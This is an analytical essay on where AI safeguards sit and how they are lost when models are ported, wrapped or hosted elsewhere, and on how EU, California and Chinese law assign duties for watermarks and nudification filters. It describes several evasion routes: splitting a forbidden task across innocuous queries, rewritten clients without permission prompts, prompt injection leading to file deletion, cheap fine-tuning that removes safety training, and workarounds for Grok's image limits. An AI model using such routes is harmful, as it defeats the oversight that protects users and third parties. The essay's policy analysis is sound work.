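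Some developers try to restrict how their models are used by publishing a separate usage policy alongside an open-source licence. Chae and colleagues think the licence usually takes precedence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use a work, contains a complete list of the conditions for redistributing it, and doesn't require users to accept anything. By this reasoning, OpenAI would have trouble enforcing its usage policy for gpt-oss against someone who relies on the Apache licence.

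A model's licence also affects its developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts them from these duties if the model's weights and some basic information are public and its free and open-source licence allows people to use, modify and distribute it. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

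FLUX's ban on commercial use is hard to reconcile with this exemption. OpenRAIL is a closer case, because it allows commercial use and forbids only particular purposes. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude non-commercial licences but leave room for proportionate safety restrictions. A developer who adds a list of forbidden uses therefore faces some legal uncertainty and perhaps extra paperwork, which is a reason to choose Apache 2.0 instead. That choice could disadvantage people who port the model, because the exemption lets the developer omit information that would naturally mention a filter.

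## Safeguards run by the service, and the wrappers around it

A company that runs a model on its own computers can enforce its rules on people who have never read a licence, because every request passes through the company's code. A wrapper leaves the company's checks in place, but it can lose checks that the original client program, which sends the requests, ran on the user's machine.

### What an operator can do that a file can't

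In the formula y = post(f_W(pre(x))), the result depends only on the text x. An operator can also take into account who sent the text, u, and what that account has sent before, h. A service therefore computes something more like

y = S(x, u, h)

Suppose a service gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1, blocks anything above 0.5, and reviews an account when its scores for the day add up to more than 3. Someone splits a forbidden task into 40 innocent-looking questions that score 0.1 each. None is blocked, but the 31st takes the total past 3, and the operator can then read the whole series and close the account. The person still gets the first 30 answers. A program on a laptop could keep a similar log, but its user could delete the log.

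Operators can also limit how fast an account sends requests, and they can correct a fault for everyone at once. Tse and colleagues contrast this with open-weight models, where a correction helps only the people who choose to install it. They add that even API providers have only a limited view of what customers do with the answers.

A service can also undermine its own safeguards by letting customers train the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The weights never left OpenAI's servers. An operator can at least inspect training examples before accepting them, which it can't do once the model is on someone else's computer.

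Wrappers make it harder to link requests to a person. An app's developer usually uses a single API key, so the operator sees all the app's customers as one account. If 1,000 customers each add an ordinary 0.2 to the daily total, the app scores 200, and the person with the 40 questions adds only 4. The operator can still block individual requests, but to spot the pattern across one customer's requests, it needs the developer either to pass on a label for each customer or to monitor for misuse.

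Anthropic's rule for companies that offer Claude Code, its coding tool, inside their own products happens to avoid this problem. *Legal and compliance* requires each end user to sign in with their own credentials and bars these companies from reselling the usage. The rule seems to be mainly about billing, but it also keeps each person's requests under a separate account.

### Where Claude Code's protections run

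Claude Code is a client that lets Claude edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Suppose a programmer asks it to tidy up a project. The client sends the request to Anthropic's servers, with its own instructions and a list of the tools Claude can use. The servers check the account and run the model, which may reply with a command to delete a folder. The client then decides whether to run that command. If it runs the command, it sends the result back, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished.

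The servers have no direct access to the folder. They can refuse to produce a command, but once they have sent one, only software on the programmer's computer can stop it from running.

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a shell command, which Anthropic describes as giving the user direct control. In manual mode, it also needs permission to change files outside the folder where the user started it, and it asks before its file tools read anything outside that folder. In auto mode, it reads such files without asking, according to Anthropic's later documentation.

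In October 2025 Anthropic added features based on sandboxing, which confines commands to chosen folders and network addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives prompt injection as one reason. Text that Claude reads while working can contain hostile instructions, and Claude might follow them and delete files. Another reason is approval fatigue. Anthropic's sandboxing guide notes that people who have to click "approve" all day may stop reading what they approve.

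| Protection | Where it runs | In a rewritten client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking before a shell command | Client | Only if the new programmer writes it |
| Limits on reading and writing outside the folder | Client | Only if the new programmer writes it |
| Sandbox | User's operating system, set up by the client | Only if the new client or the user sets it up |
| Claude's refusal training | Weights on the server | Stays |
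| Account checks, rate limits and abuse filters | Server | Stay |

The last two rows hold only if the new client still sends its requests to Claude. If the user connects it to another company's model, that company's checks apply instead, and a model running on the user's own machine may have no checks around it.

Permission prompts are probably more likely than an output filter to survive a rewrite, because everyone who has used Claude Code has seen them. But they interrupt people, so some users may prefer a client without them. A programmer who drops them exposes the user's files to mistakes that the server can't prevent.

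### The source leak and Claw Code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published most of what a programmer would need to rebuild its Claude Code client. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file from which people reconstructed roughly 512,000 lines of code, as TechSpot reported. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging. It withdrew the package, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to the newsletter article *Inside Claude Code*.

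*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak exposed Claude's harness but not its weights. The harness is the software that gives the model directions for using tools, along with some of its guardrails and other instructions. Nolan expected that some developers might make open-source versions of it. A security researcher told her that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers look for ways around its safeguards.

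The leak did not disable any of the server's checks. It also let anyone writing a new client read exactly how Anthropic had built the old one's protections, which gave them an unusually good chance to keep those protections.

One of the rewrites, Claw Code, is written in Python. Its author, instructkr, calls it a clean-room rewrite, but also says that the work started with "reading the original harness structure" and that the same automated session then produced the new code. The Python code may still be original, but the process lacked the separation Compaq kept between reading the original and writing the new code.

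The author claims to have captured the architectural patterns of Claude Code's harness. A programmer could do that and still leave out the confirmation prompt before a deletion, or include it but turn it off by default. Users of any rewritten client would have to check this themselves, which they could do fairly easily by asking it to delete a file they don't need.

### Anthropic's limits on other clients

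Operators can try to keep rewritten clients out. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had let people use their Claude subscriptions by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. In January 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks and blocked such clients. Its abuse filters also automatically banned some users' accounts. VentureBeat reported that these bans were an error and that Anthropic was reversing them.

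The dispute was mostly about money and reliability. The top subscription cost $200 a month, and one user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said that clients posing as the official one produced unusual traffic without the telemetry (usage data) that Claude Code sends back, so Anthropic had trouble with debugging, rate limits and support (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

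The missing telemetry could also affect safety. If an operator relies on data from the official client to monitor misuse, a rewritten client can weaken that monitoring without changing anything on the server. Shihipar's explanation doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring worked this way.

Anthropic left the paid API open to other clients throughout. OpenCode's team quickly launched a $200 plan that reportedly went through an enterprise API gateway, and added support for ChatGPT subscriptions. So Anthropic changed how users of rewritten clients paid for Claude, but didn't require those clients to ask the user before running a command. Anthropic would have trouble enforcing such a requirement, because a client can falsely report that the user approved a command.

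In May Anthropic allowed outside agent tools back onto paid plans, but charged their use against a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Neither rule change required users to install anything.

Anthropic also relies on contract for its official client. Companies that include Claude Code in their products may not modify it. This should preserve Claude Code's permission prompts in those products, but not in clients that other programmers write themselves.

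### Grok on X and in its own app

A company can also safeguard its own model in one product but not in another. Elon Musk's xAI offers its chatbot Grok both on the social network X and in a separate app. In the summer of 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content, and around the turn of the year people on X began using Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

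Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them contained sexualised imagery of women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images. The separate Grok app still let people generate images without one, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On X, the restriction covered only free users who asked for an edit in a public reply to Grok. TechSpot found that they could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in the mobile app.

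X announced stricter measures on 14 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. The company also promised to block such images on X in places where they are illegal.

Two days later, Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported for PBS that the separate app was still generating explicit images. Diciu reported for the radio station LBC that Guardian journalists had used it to turn photographs of fully clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis, and could then post the clips on X. Restricting the Grok account therefore didn't keep the images off X.

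The Independent reports that nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another on 14–16 January and again on 27–28 January. Grok still produced sexualised images, even when the reporters warned that the person in the picture did not consent (Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026)). Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that Grok's public account on X produced fewer of them than before.

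Some of these later images may have got past a filter that existed but worked badly. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who could not see Grok's internal safety systems, told PBS that users find creative ways around guardrails. The reports from 9 January are better evidence of a missing check, because they describe the app as unchanged.

The app and X probably used the same image model or very similar ones, and no outsider had rewritten anything. But each product had its own code, so a restriction in one didn't carry over to the others, much as a filter in reference code doesn't carry over to a port. xAI could have avoided this by checking every picture before sending it to any product, though rules that depend on the user's country would still need information from the product.

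The law also applied differently to X and the standalone Grok service. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X but announced in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service.

### One closed model in several clouds

Different companies can operate the same closed model. For example, people can use Claude Code with Claude models from Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. Each cloud company could add its own filters or keep different logs. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of how they filter the same Claude model, so it's unclear whether a request that one blocks would get through another.

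Anthropic documents one case in which legal protection depends on how a customer connects to Claude Code. Its agreement for handling patient data under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, can cover Claude Code, but in the standard HIPAA configuration it doesn't cover use routed through another company's cloud or a gateway. A hospital that switched to one of these routes would need to arrange its protection again, though its staff might notice no difference in the program.

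### Hosts of open-weight models

Each company that hosts an open-weight model decides for itself what to check. Hosts already differ in accuracy and default settings, and some let API customers skip the image checker. Tse and colleagues write that "developer-side controls do not travel with the weights". A developer may check identities and ban abusers on its own API, but another company that downloads the weights gets neither the identity checks nor the list of banned accounts.

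Their framework divides potential users into four groups, from ordinary users who run existing tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. An API operator can admit some of these users and refuse others, whereas a public download is open to all of them. The groups can also help each other. For example, a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to run without any special skill.

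Tse and colleagues therefore see distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after a release. A distribution platform such as Hugging Face or ModelScope can restrict downloads, ask who wants a model, or take down a version stripped of its safeguards, but it can't see what people do with a file after they download it. A company that runs the model for users can screen each request, as the operator of a closed model does.

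Hosting also makes guard models more useful. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can switch a guard model off, but a host's customers don't control its servers. If the host runs a guard model on every request and offers no setting to disable it, customers can't remove it, though they can still try to fool it.

A developer can use its own service as a temporary stage before releasing the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened broader access and the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Once the weights are public, the developer can still watch for abuse on its own API and infer what people might be doing with downloaded copies, but Tse and colleagues admit that such indirect signals don't close the monitoring gap.

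Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and would benefit if hosts and platforms carried more of the responsibility. But the framework also gives developers substantial duties, including testing what a skilled attacker could get out of a model and suspending a release that crosses a red line.

### Objections to relying on hosts

People can avoid a host's checks by running the model themselves, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, outside any monitored cloud. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can push people to systems where nobody can audit what they do.

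Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so hosts should matter more for these models than for small ones. It is hard to say how much more, because there seems to be no good public figure for the share of open-weight use that passes through hosts. Gomes mentions that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, but that is a count of published models and doesn't show where people ran them.

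His evidence that restrictions displace use is also indirect. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Many of those tools are probably online services, so employees who escaped their employer's oversight may still have been subject to the service operator's.

Gomes wants to move some of the control into the chips, which could verify what they run wherever they are. In principle, this would cover people who host models themselves. Tse and colleagues call such hardware methods promising but say nobody has demonstrated them for frontier models.

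Even people who don't intend to misuse a model have a privacy reason to self-host, because an operator has to process requests to screen them and keep records to spot patterns. Hospitals and law firms may need to keep sensitive data on their own premises. Organisations of that size can act as their own operators and keep the filters and logs on site. An individual running a model on a laptop has no equivalent, and outside monitoring of that laptop would be much more intrusive than monitoring a shared service.

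Relying on operators also gives them a lot of power, and Anthropic has used its power against competitors. VentureBeat recounts that Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025 with less than a week's notice. In August it revoked OpenAI's access, which OpenAI had reportedly been using to compare models and test safety responses. Staff at xAI lost access in January 2026. An operator can cut off a competitor the same way it cuts off a criminal, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its rules on logins without prior notice. Many countries depend on foreign companies. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those had the graphics processors that AI models need.

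Open weights reduce this dependence, because a customer cut off by one host can get the same model from another. But so can someone banned for abuse. Hosts could make bans more effective by sharing information about abusers, and Tse and colleagues suggest sharing early warnings and incident response across the industry. If hosts shared the names of banned customers, though, someone banned by mistake, as happened in January, could lose access to other hosts too.

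## Where current laws place the duty

Hosts and developers mostly decide for themselves which safeguards to run. A statute can make safeguards mandatory, even for a programmer who copied no code and agreed to no terms. Whether the statute covers a port or a wrapper depends on whether it regulates models, complete systems, online services or distribution platforms.

The main rules of this kind concern marks on AI-generated content and protection against sexual images of real people and children.

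| Rule | What it regulates | Who owes the duty | Does a port or wrapper escape? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU marking duty | AI systems | The system's provider | A port does if nobody supplies it commercially; a wrapper sold as a product doesn't |
| EU nudification ban | AI systems | The system's provider, and professional users who make the banned material | The same as for the marking duty |
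| California AI Transparency Act | Systems that generate images, video or audio | Whoever produces the system, and licensees who get a notice | A port probably doesn't; a wrapper is less clear |
| California hosting rule, from January 2027 | Platforms that offer code or weights for download | The platform | A port does as long as the platform doesn't know about it |
| Chinese labelling measures | Online services | The service provider | A port does until someone runs it as a public service; a public wrapper doesn't |

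### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. In the formula y = post(f_W(pre(x))), f_W is the model, and the whole chain is a system once people have a way to use it. Two ports of the same weights are therefore one model in two systems.

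Each system can have its own provider. The Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not the system is free. A company that builds an app on someone else's model is therefore the provider of the app.

A laboratory that publishes only a weights file has provided a model. If it adds a script that turns prompts into pictures, it may have provided a system too. The recital mentions a user interface only as an example and sets no minimum, so a command-line interface might be enough.

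### The EU's duty to mark output

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes most of Article 50(2), which requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to make sure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user gives them, or to uses that the law authorises for dealing with crime. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

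Like the filter clause in the FLUX licence, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires a result without specifying the program that must produce it. Someone who sells a system built on a port has to mark its output even if the port has no watermarking code or the original model never had a watermark. The duty also covers re-creations of the model, which a licence on the original weights can't cover.

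Open-source systems get no exemption from this duty. Article 2(12) excludes systems under free and open-source licences from most of the Act, but not a system that "falls under Article 5 or 50". A separate exemption spares developers of open-source models some documentation. It makes sense not to exempt marking, because marks help people who come across a picture later, whatever the software's licence.

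A volunteer's port may also escape the duty to mark output because, under the Act, supplying a system puts it on the market only if this happens in the course of a commercial activity, and someone who posts a port as a hobby probably isn't engaged in one. Giving software away can still be commercial. Whether it is depends on the facts of each case under EU product law, including how regularly someone supplies a product. A company that offers a free port to attract customers to its paid hosting would probably have to mark the output.

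The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers with systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. It also postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

One of those postponed rules could be a useful template for a rule on watermarks. When a company turns someone else's system into a new high-risk system, the original provider will normally have to tell that company about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail. The Act does not similarly require a laboratory to tell people who port its model that the watermark is in the script.

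### The code of practice and open-weight models

The AI Act doesn't specify how to mark output, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice. The Commission announced the final version on 10 June 2026 and described it as voluntary (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing isn't conclusive proof.

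The first draft went further on open-weight models than the final version. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft suggested that developers encode marks in these models' weights during training to help companies that build on the models. In its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (April 2026), the human rights organisation WITNESS urged the drafters not to remove this measure.

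The final Code has no separate measure for open-weight models. Developers who publish only a model may sign the Code, which encourages them to build marking into the model, as Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes. The Code defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. An open-weight developer who provides no system can therefore leave the watermark out of the weights without breaking either the Act or the Code.

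Under the Code, system providers should mark images, audio and video in two layers: digitally signed metadata stating that AI generated or manipulated the content, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Another company, such as the model's developer, may supply the marking technology, but the system provider remains responsible for the result.

Even an excellent watermark in the weights would supply only one of these layers. The program that saves the file has to write the metadata, so every port needs new code to do so. The signature requires a private key, which is hard to keep secret in a program that runs on the user's computer. The Code relaxes its rules on protecting the key for such local programs. Someone who extracts the key could sign false statements, much as anyone can forge Sesame's watermark because its key is public.

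For ordinary text, which can't carry metadata, a watermark alone is enough. The Code requires one for passages over 200 tokens and allows it to be less reliable in these passages than in very long texts. A watermark such as GaussMark, which needs no special inference code, could therefore do all the marking a text model needs. The developer would still have to provide a way to detect it, since GaussMark's detector needs the secret key.

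The Code also includes rules against removing marks. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, signatories must keep existing metadata where feasible when their systems transform someone else's content, and their terms must forbid users from deliberately removing it. These rules protect only existing marks, so they don't help when a port never added one.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

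The Digital Omnibus also added a ban that can require a filter. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market if it generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A general-purpose image generator that can produce this material, though nobody designed it to, falls under the ban only if it meets two further conditions. Generating the material must be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that needs no "significant technical modification", and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. In practice, the provider must reliably prevent such output, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that it observes or hears about.

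Recital 12 of the amendments lists possible safeguards at every layer, from data cleaning and refusal training to output filters and abuse detection. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider can choose among them, but the choice affects anyone who ports the model. If the developer relied on a filter in the reference code, a port without that filter may be illegal to market. A port has far fewer safeguards to replace if the original model can't produce realistic nudity because its developer cleaned the training data.

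It is unclear how the ban applies to a filter that users can disable by changing one line of code. Under Recital 12, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant technical modification. If a one-line change is not significant, a filter in published code might not be adequate by itself, and the developer would also need a safeguard in the weights. Otherwise, the filter might be enough for the developer's own release. The ban has applied for only a few days, and no court has yet interpreted "significant technical modification".

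The recital allows for the limits of open releases by requiring any corrective measures to be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, and it gives open-source releases as an example.

The ban is less strict for users than for providers. A company may do lawful work, such as making product pictures, with a system that lacks adequate safeguards, as long as it isn't trying to make the banned material. Someone using a port for purely personal purposes isn't a "deployer", the Act's word for a user with legal duties, so the ban on use doesn't cover them. Criminal law may still apply to what they make.

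### California's licensing and hosting rules

California came closest to an explicit rule against losing a watermark when one company licenses a system to another. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, which the legislature passed in 2024, requires a "latent disclosure", a hidden machine-readable mark, in images, video and audio, but not in text. The Act's original text, in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), required providers to bind licensees by contract to keep the marking capability. If a provider learned that a licensee had removed it, the provider had 96 hours to revoke the licence.

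At first the Act covered only systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, as the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* records. The contract and revocation rules then applied for only about two months, until another law, SB 1000, replaced them with immediate effect on 30 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

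SB 1000 also removed the size threshold. The Act now applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California (CalMatters, 2026). The word "codes" arguably covers a programmer who ports a model by writing new inference code and publishing it with the weights, even without training anything. The definition doesn't require commercial activity, so hobbyists could also have to apply the mark.

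Under the new rules, a provider must tell each licensee about the Act's requirements when it grants the licence. The provider doesn't have to look for violations, but if it knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that the system no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it, and to report which it did. If the licensee does neither or doesn't report back, the provider must inform California's Attorney General.

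Under the final text, an open-weight developer can send a notice instead of revoking the licence. This solves a problem for developers who use Apache 2.0, who could hardly have complied with a duty to revoke because its copyright licence is irrevocable. The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog article about an August draft of the bill, noted that a coalition including GitHub had objected to revocation.

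The Act also requires more information than most watermarks carry. The mark must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. It must also show whether the system created or altered the content. Stable Diffusion's original watermark contains only the system's name and version. A decoder trained to hide the same 48-bit message in every picture can't record the date. As under the EU's Code, the surrounding program has to add the missing information, so a port can lose it.

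AB 853 added a further rule for websites that offer the source code or weights of a generative AI system for download. According to CalMatters' summary, from 1 January 2027 these sites may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. The rule clearly covers sites like Hugging Face and GitHub. This is the only one of these rules that could make a download site remove a port without a watermark, whatever the port author's own obligations.

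The Build argues that removing the threshold greatly expands this rule. Platforms that once had to worry about the systems of perhaps a dozen large companies may now have to worry about a model from anyone. According to the article, they will probably respond with automatic filters, geographic blocks or a requirement that uploaders vouch for their models, instead of checking each model carefully.

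The word "knowingly" also gives programmers a reason not to disclose that a port lacks a watermark. Saying so in the README helps users, but it also gives the platform evidence that the port may be illegal to host. If the programmer says nothing, as the people who ported Sesame's speech model did, the platform has less reason to act.

The Act's requirements for open-weight models are also unclear. The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but the duty applies only where technically feasible. The Build points out that users who have the weights can delete a watermarking step or train a mark away. It concludes that either the feasibility clause excuses open-weight models from the requirement or publishing them in California is illegal. A court could instead require the best feasible mark, which might mean one in the weights.

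### The vetoed SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made the original developer responsible for what happened to copies of a model. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill concerned catastrophic harm, not watermarks, and covered only models that were extremely expensive to train.

The key term for ports in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (text in AGORA) was "covered model derivative". According to the law firm Pillsbury, this included copies of a covered model that were unmodified, fine-tuned, changed in other ways after training, or combined with other software. Fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million would instead have produced a new covered model.

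A port is a copy of the weights combined with other software, so it would have been a derivative no matter who wrote the code. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A re-creation would not have been a derivative, because it contains no copy of the weights.

This approach keeps the duty with a company that has lawyers and money, which avoids the gap that a volunteer's port can create. But an open-weight developer can't control the other software, so it could have met the duty only by building safeguards into the weights, testing the model before release, or not releasing it. SB 53, a pared-down successor that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

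### China's labelling measures

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content apply to companies that provide online services for generating text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Four government agencies issued the measures on 14 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September that year, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

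The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025, in translation) require the companies to add explicit labels that users can see or hear, and implicit labels in the file's metadata. Where an explicit label is required, files that users download or export must also contain it. The measures encourage watermarks inside the content but don't require them.

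Publishing a weights file or a port doesn't in itself provide an online service, so these duties begin only when someone offers the model to the public. They then apply regardless of who wrote the software. China's rules on generative AI count a company as a provider even if its product is a wrapper around another company's API. It is less clear whether the duties cover an app that runs entirely on the user's phone, since its maker may not be operating an online service.

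China also places duties on app stores, social media platforms and users. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling materials. Social media platforms must look for implicit labels in the files people upload, and users who post AI-generated content must declare it. If a port writes no metadata, a platform can still label a picture as suspected AI content when it finds other signs of generation.

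### One model under all these laws

Suppose that in January 2027 a lab publishes an image generator under Apache 2.0, along with a script that runs it and watermarks the images. A volunteer ports the model to phones, leaves out the watermark and uploads the port with the weights to a download site. A company then builds a photo app on the port and sells it in the EU, California and mainland China.

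In the EU, the laboratory has to mark the output only if its script makes the release a system rather than just a model, and the release is commercial. The script already adds a watermark, though that alone wouldn't meet the Code's standard of two layers. Even then, the laboratory doesn't have to make the watermark survive the volunteer's port. China's labelling duties don't apply to the laboratory unless it also runs a public service, such as an online demo.

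California requires more of the laboratory, which must include all the required information in its mark, offer a free tool for checking pictures, and tell licensees about their obligations, perhaps in a notice beside the licence. The laboratory doesn't have to search for ports. But if it learns that this volunteer's port has no mark, and can identify the volunteer, it probably has to act within 72 hours. It could argue that the volunteer wrote a new system and didn't modify the licensed one, but a court might well reject that argument because the weights are the same.

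The volunteer probably has no duty in the EU, because the port is a hobby, and none in China. In California, the volunteer may also count as a provider and have to supply the same mark and checking tool as the laboratory. A volunteer who lives elsewhere might never hear of the rule, and the state would have trouble enforcing it against them. It is easier to enforce the law against the download site, which has to stop offering the port once its operator knows that the port adds no mark.

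The company has to mark its pictures in the EU, in California and, if its app counts as an online service there, in China. The EU requires a machine-readable mark, California requires one with specific details, and China requires a visible label as well as metadata. The company can't use the port's lack of a watermark as an excuse. Yet it may never have seen the laboratory's script, and the port's documentation may not mention that the watermark is missing. The company could check with the laboratory's detector, but only if it knew there was a watermark to look for.

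If the company had instead built its app on a hosted version of the laboratory's model, the pictures would already carry the operator's marks when the app received them. The app could still lose the metadata by converting the files to another format. In the EU, the company would remain responsible as the provider of its own system, so it would have to check the files its customers receive, not only the files the API returns.

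The clearest gap arises when someone downloads the port and makes pictures at home. EU law doesn't require the laboratory, the volunteer or this user to put a machine-readable mark on the pictures. China's rules apply once the user posts a picture on a Chinese platform. From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to look for provenance data, but these pictures contain none. If the model generated text instead of pictures, California's Act wouldn't apply to anyone involved.

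Suppose the volunteer had left out a nudity filter instead of the watermark, and the weights can produce realistic nude pictures of real people. The company couldn't lawfully sell the app in the EU until it added adequate safeguards. The volunteer's free port would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason as before. The laboratory might be in more trouble than with the watermark, at least if its own release counts as a system on the EU market, because regulators could ask whether a filter so easily left out was ever an adequate safeguard.
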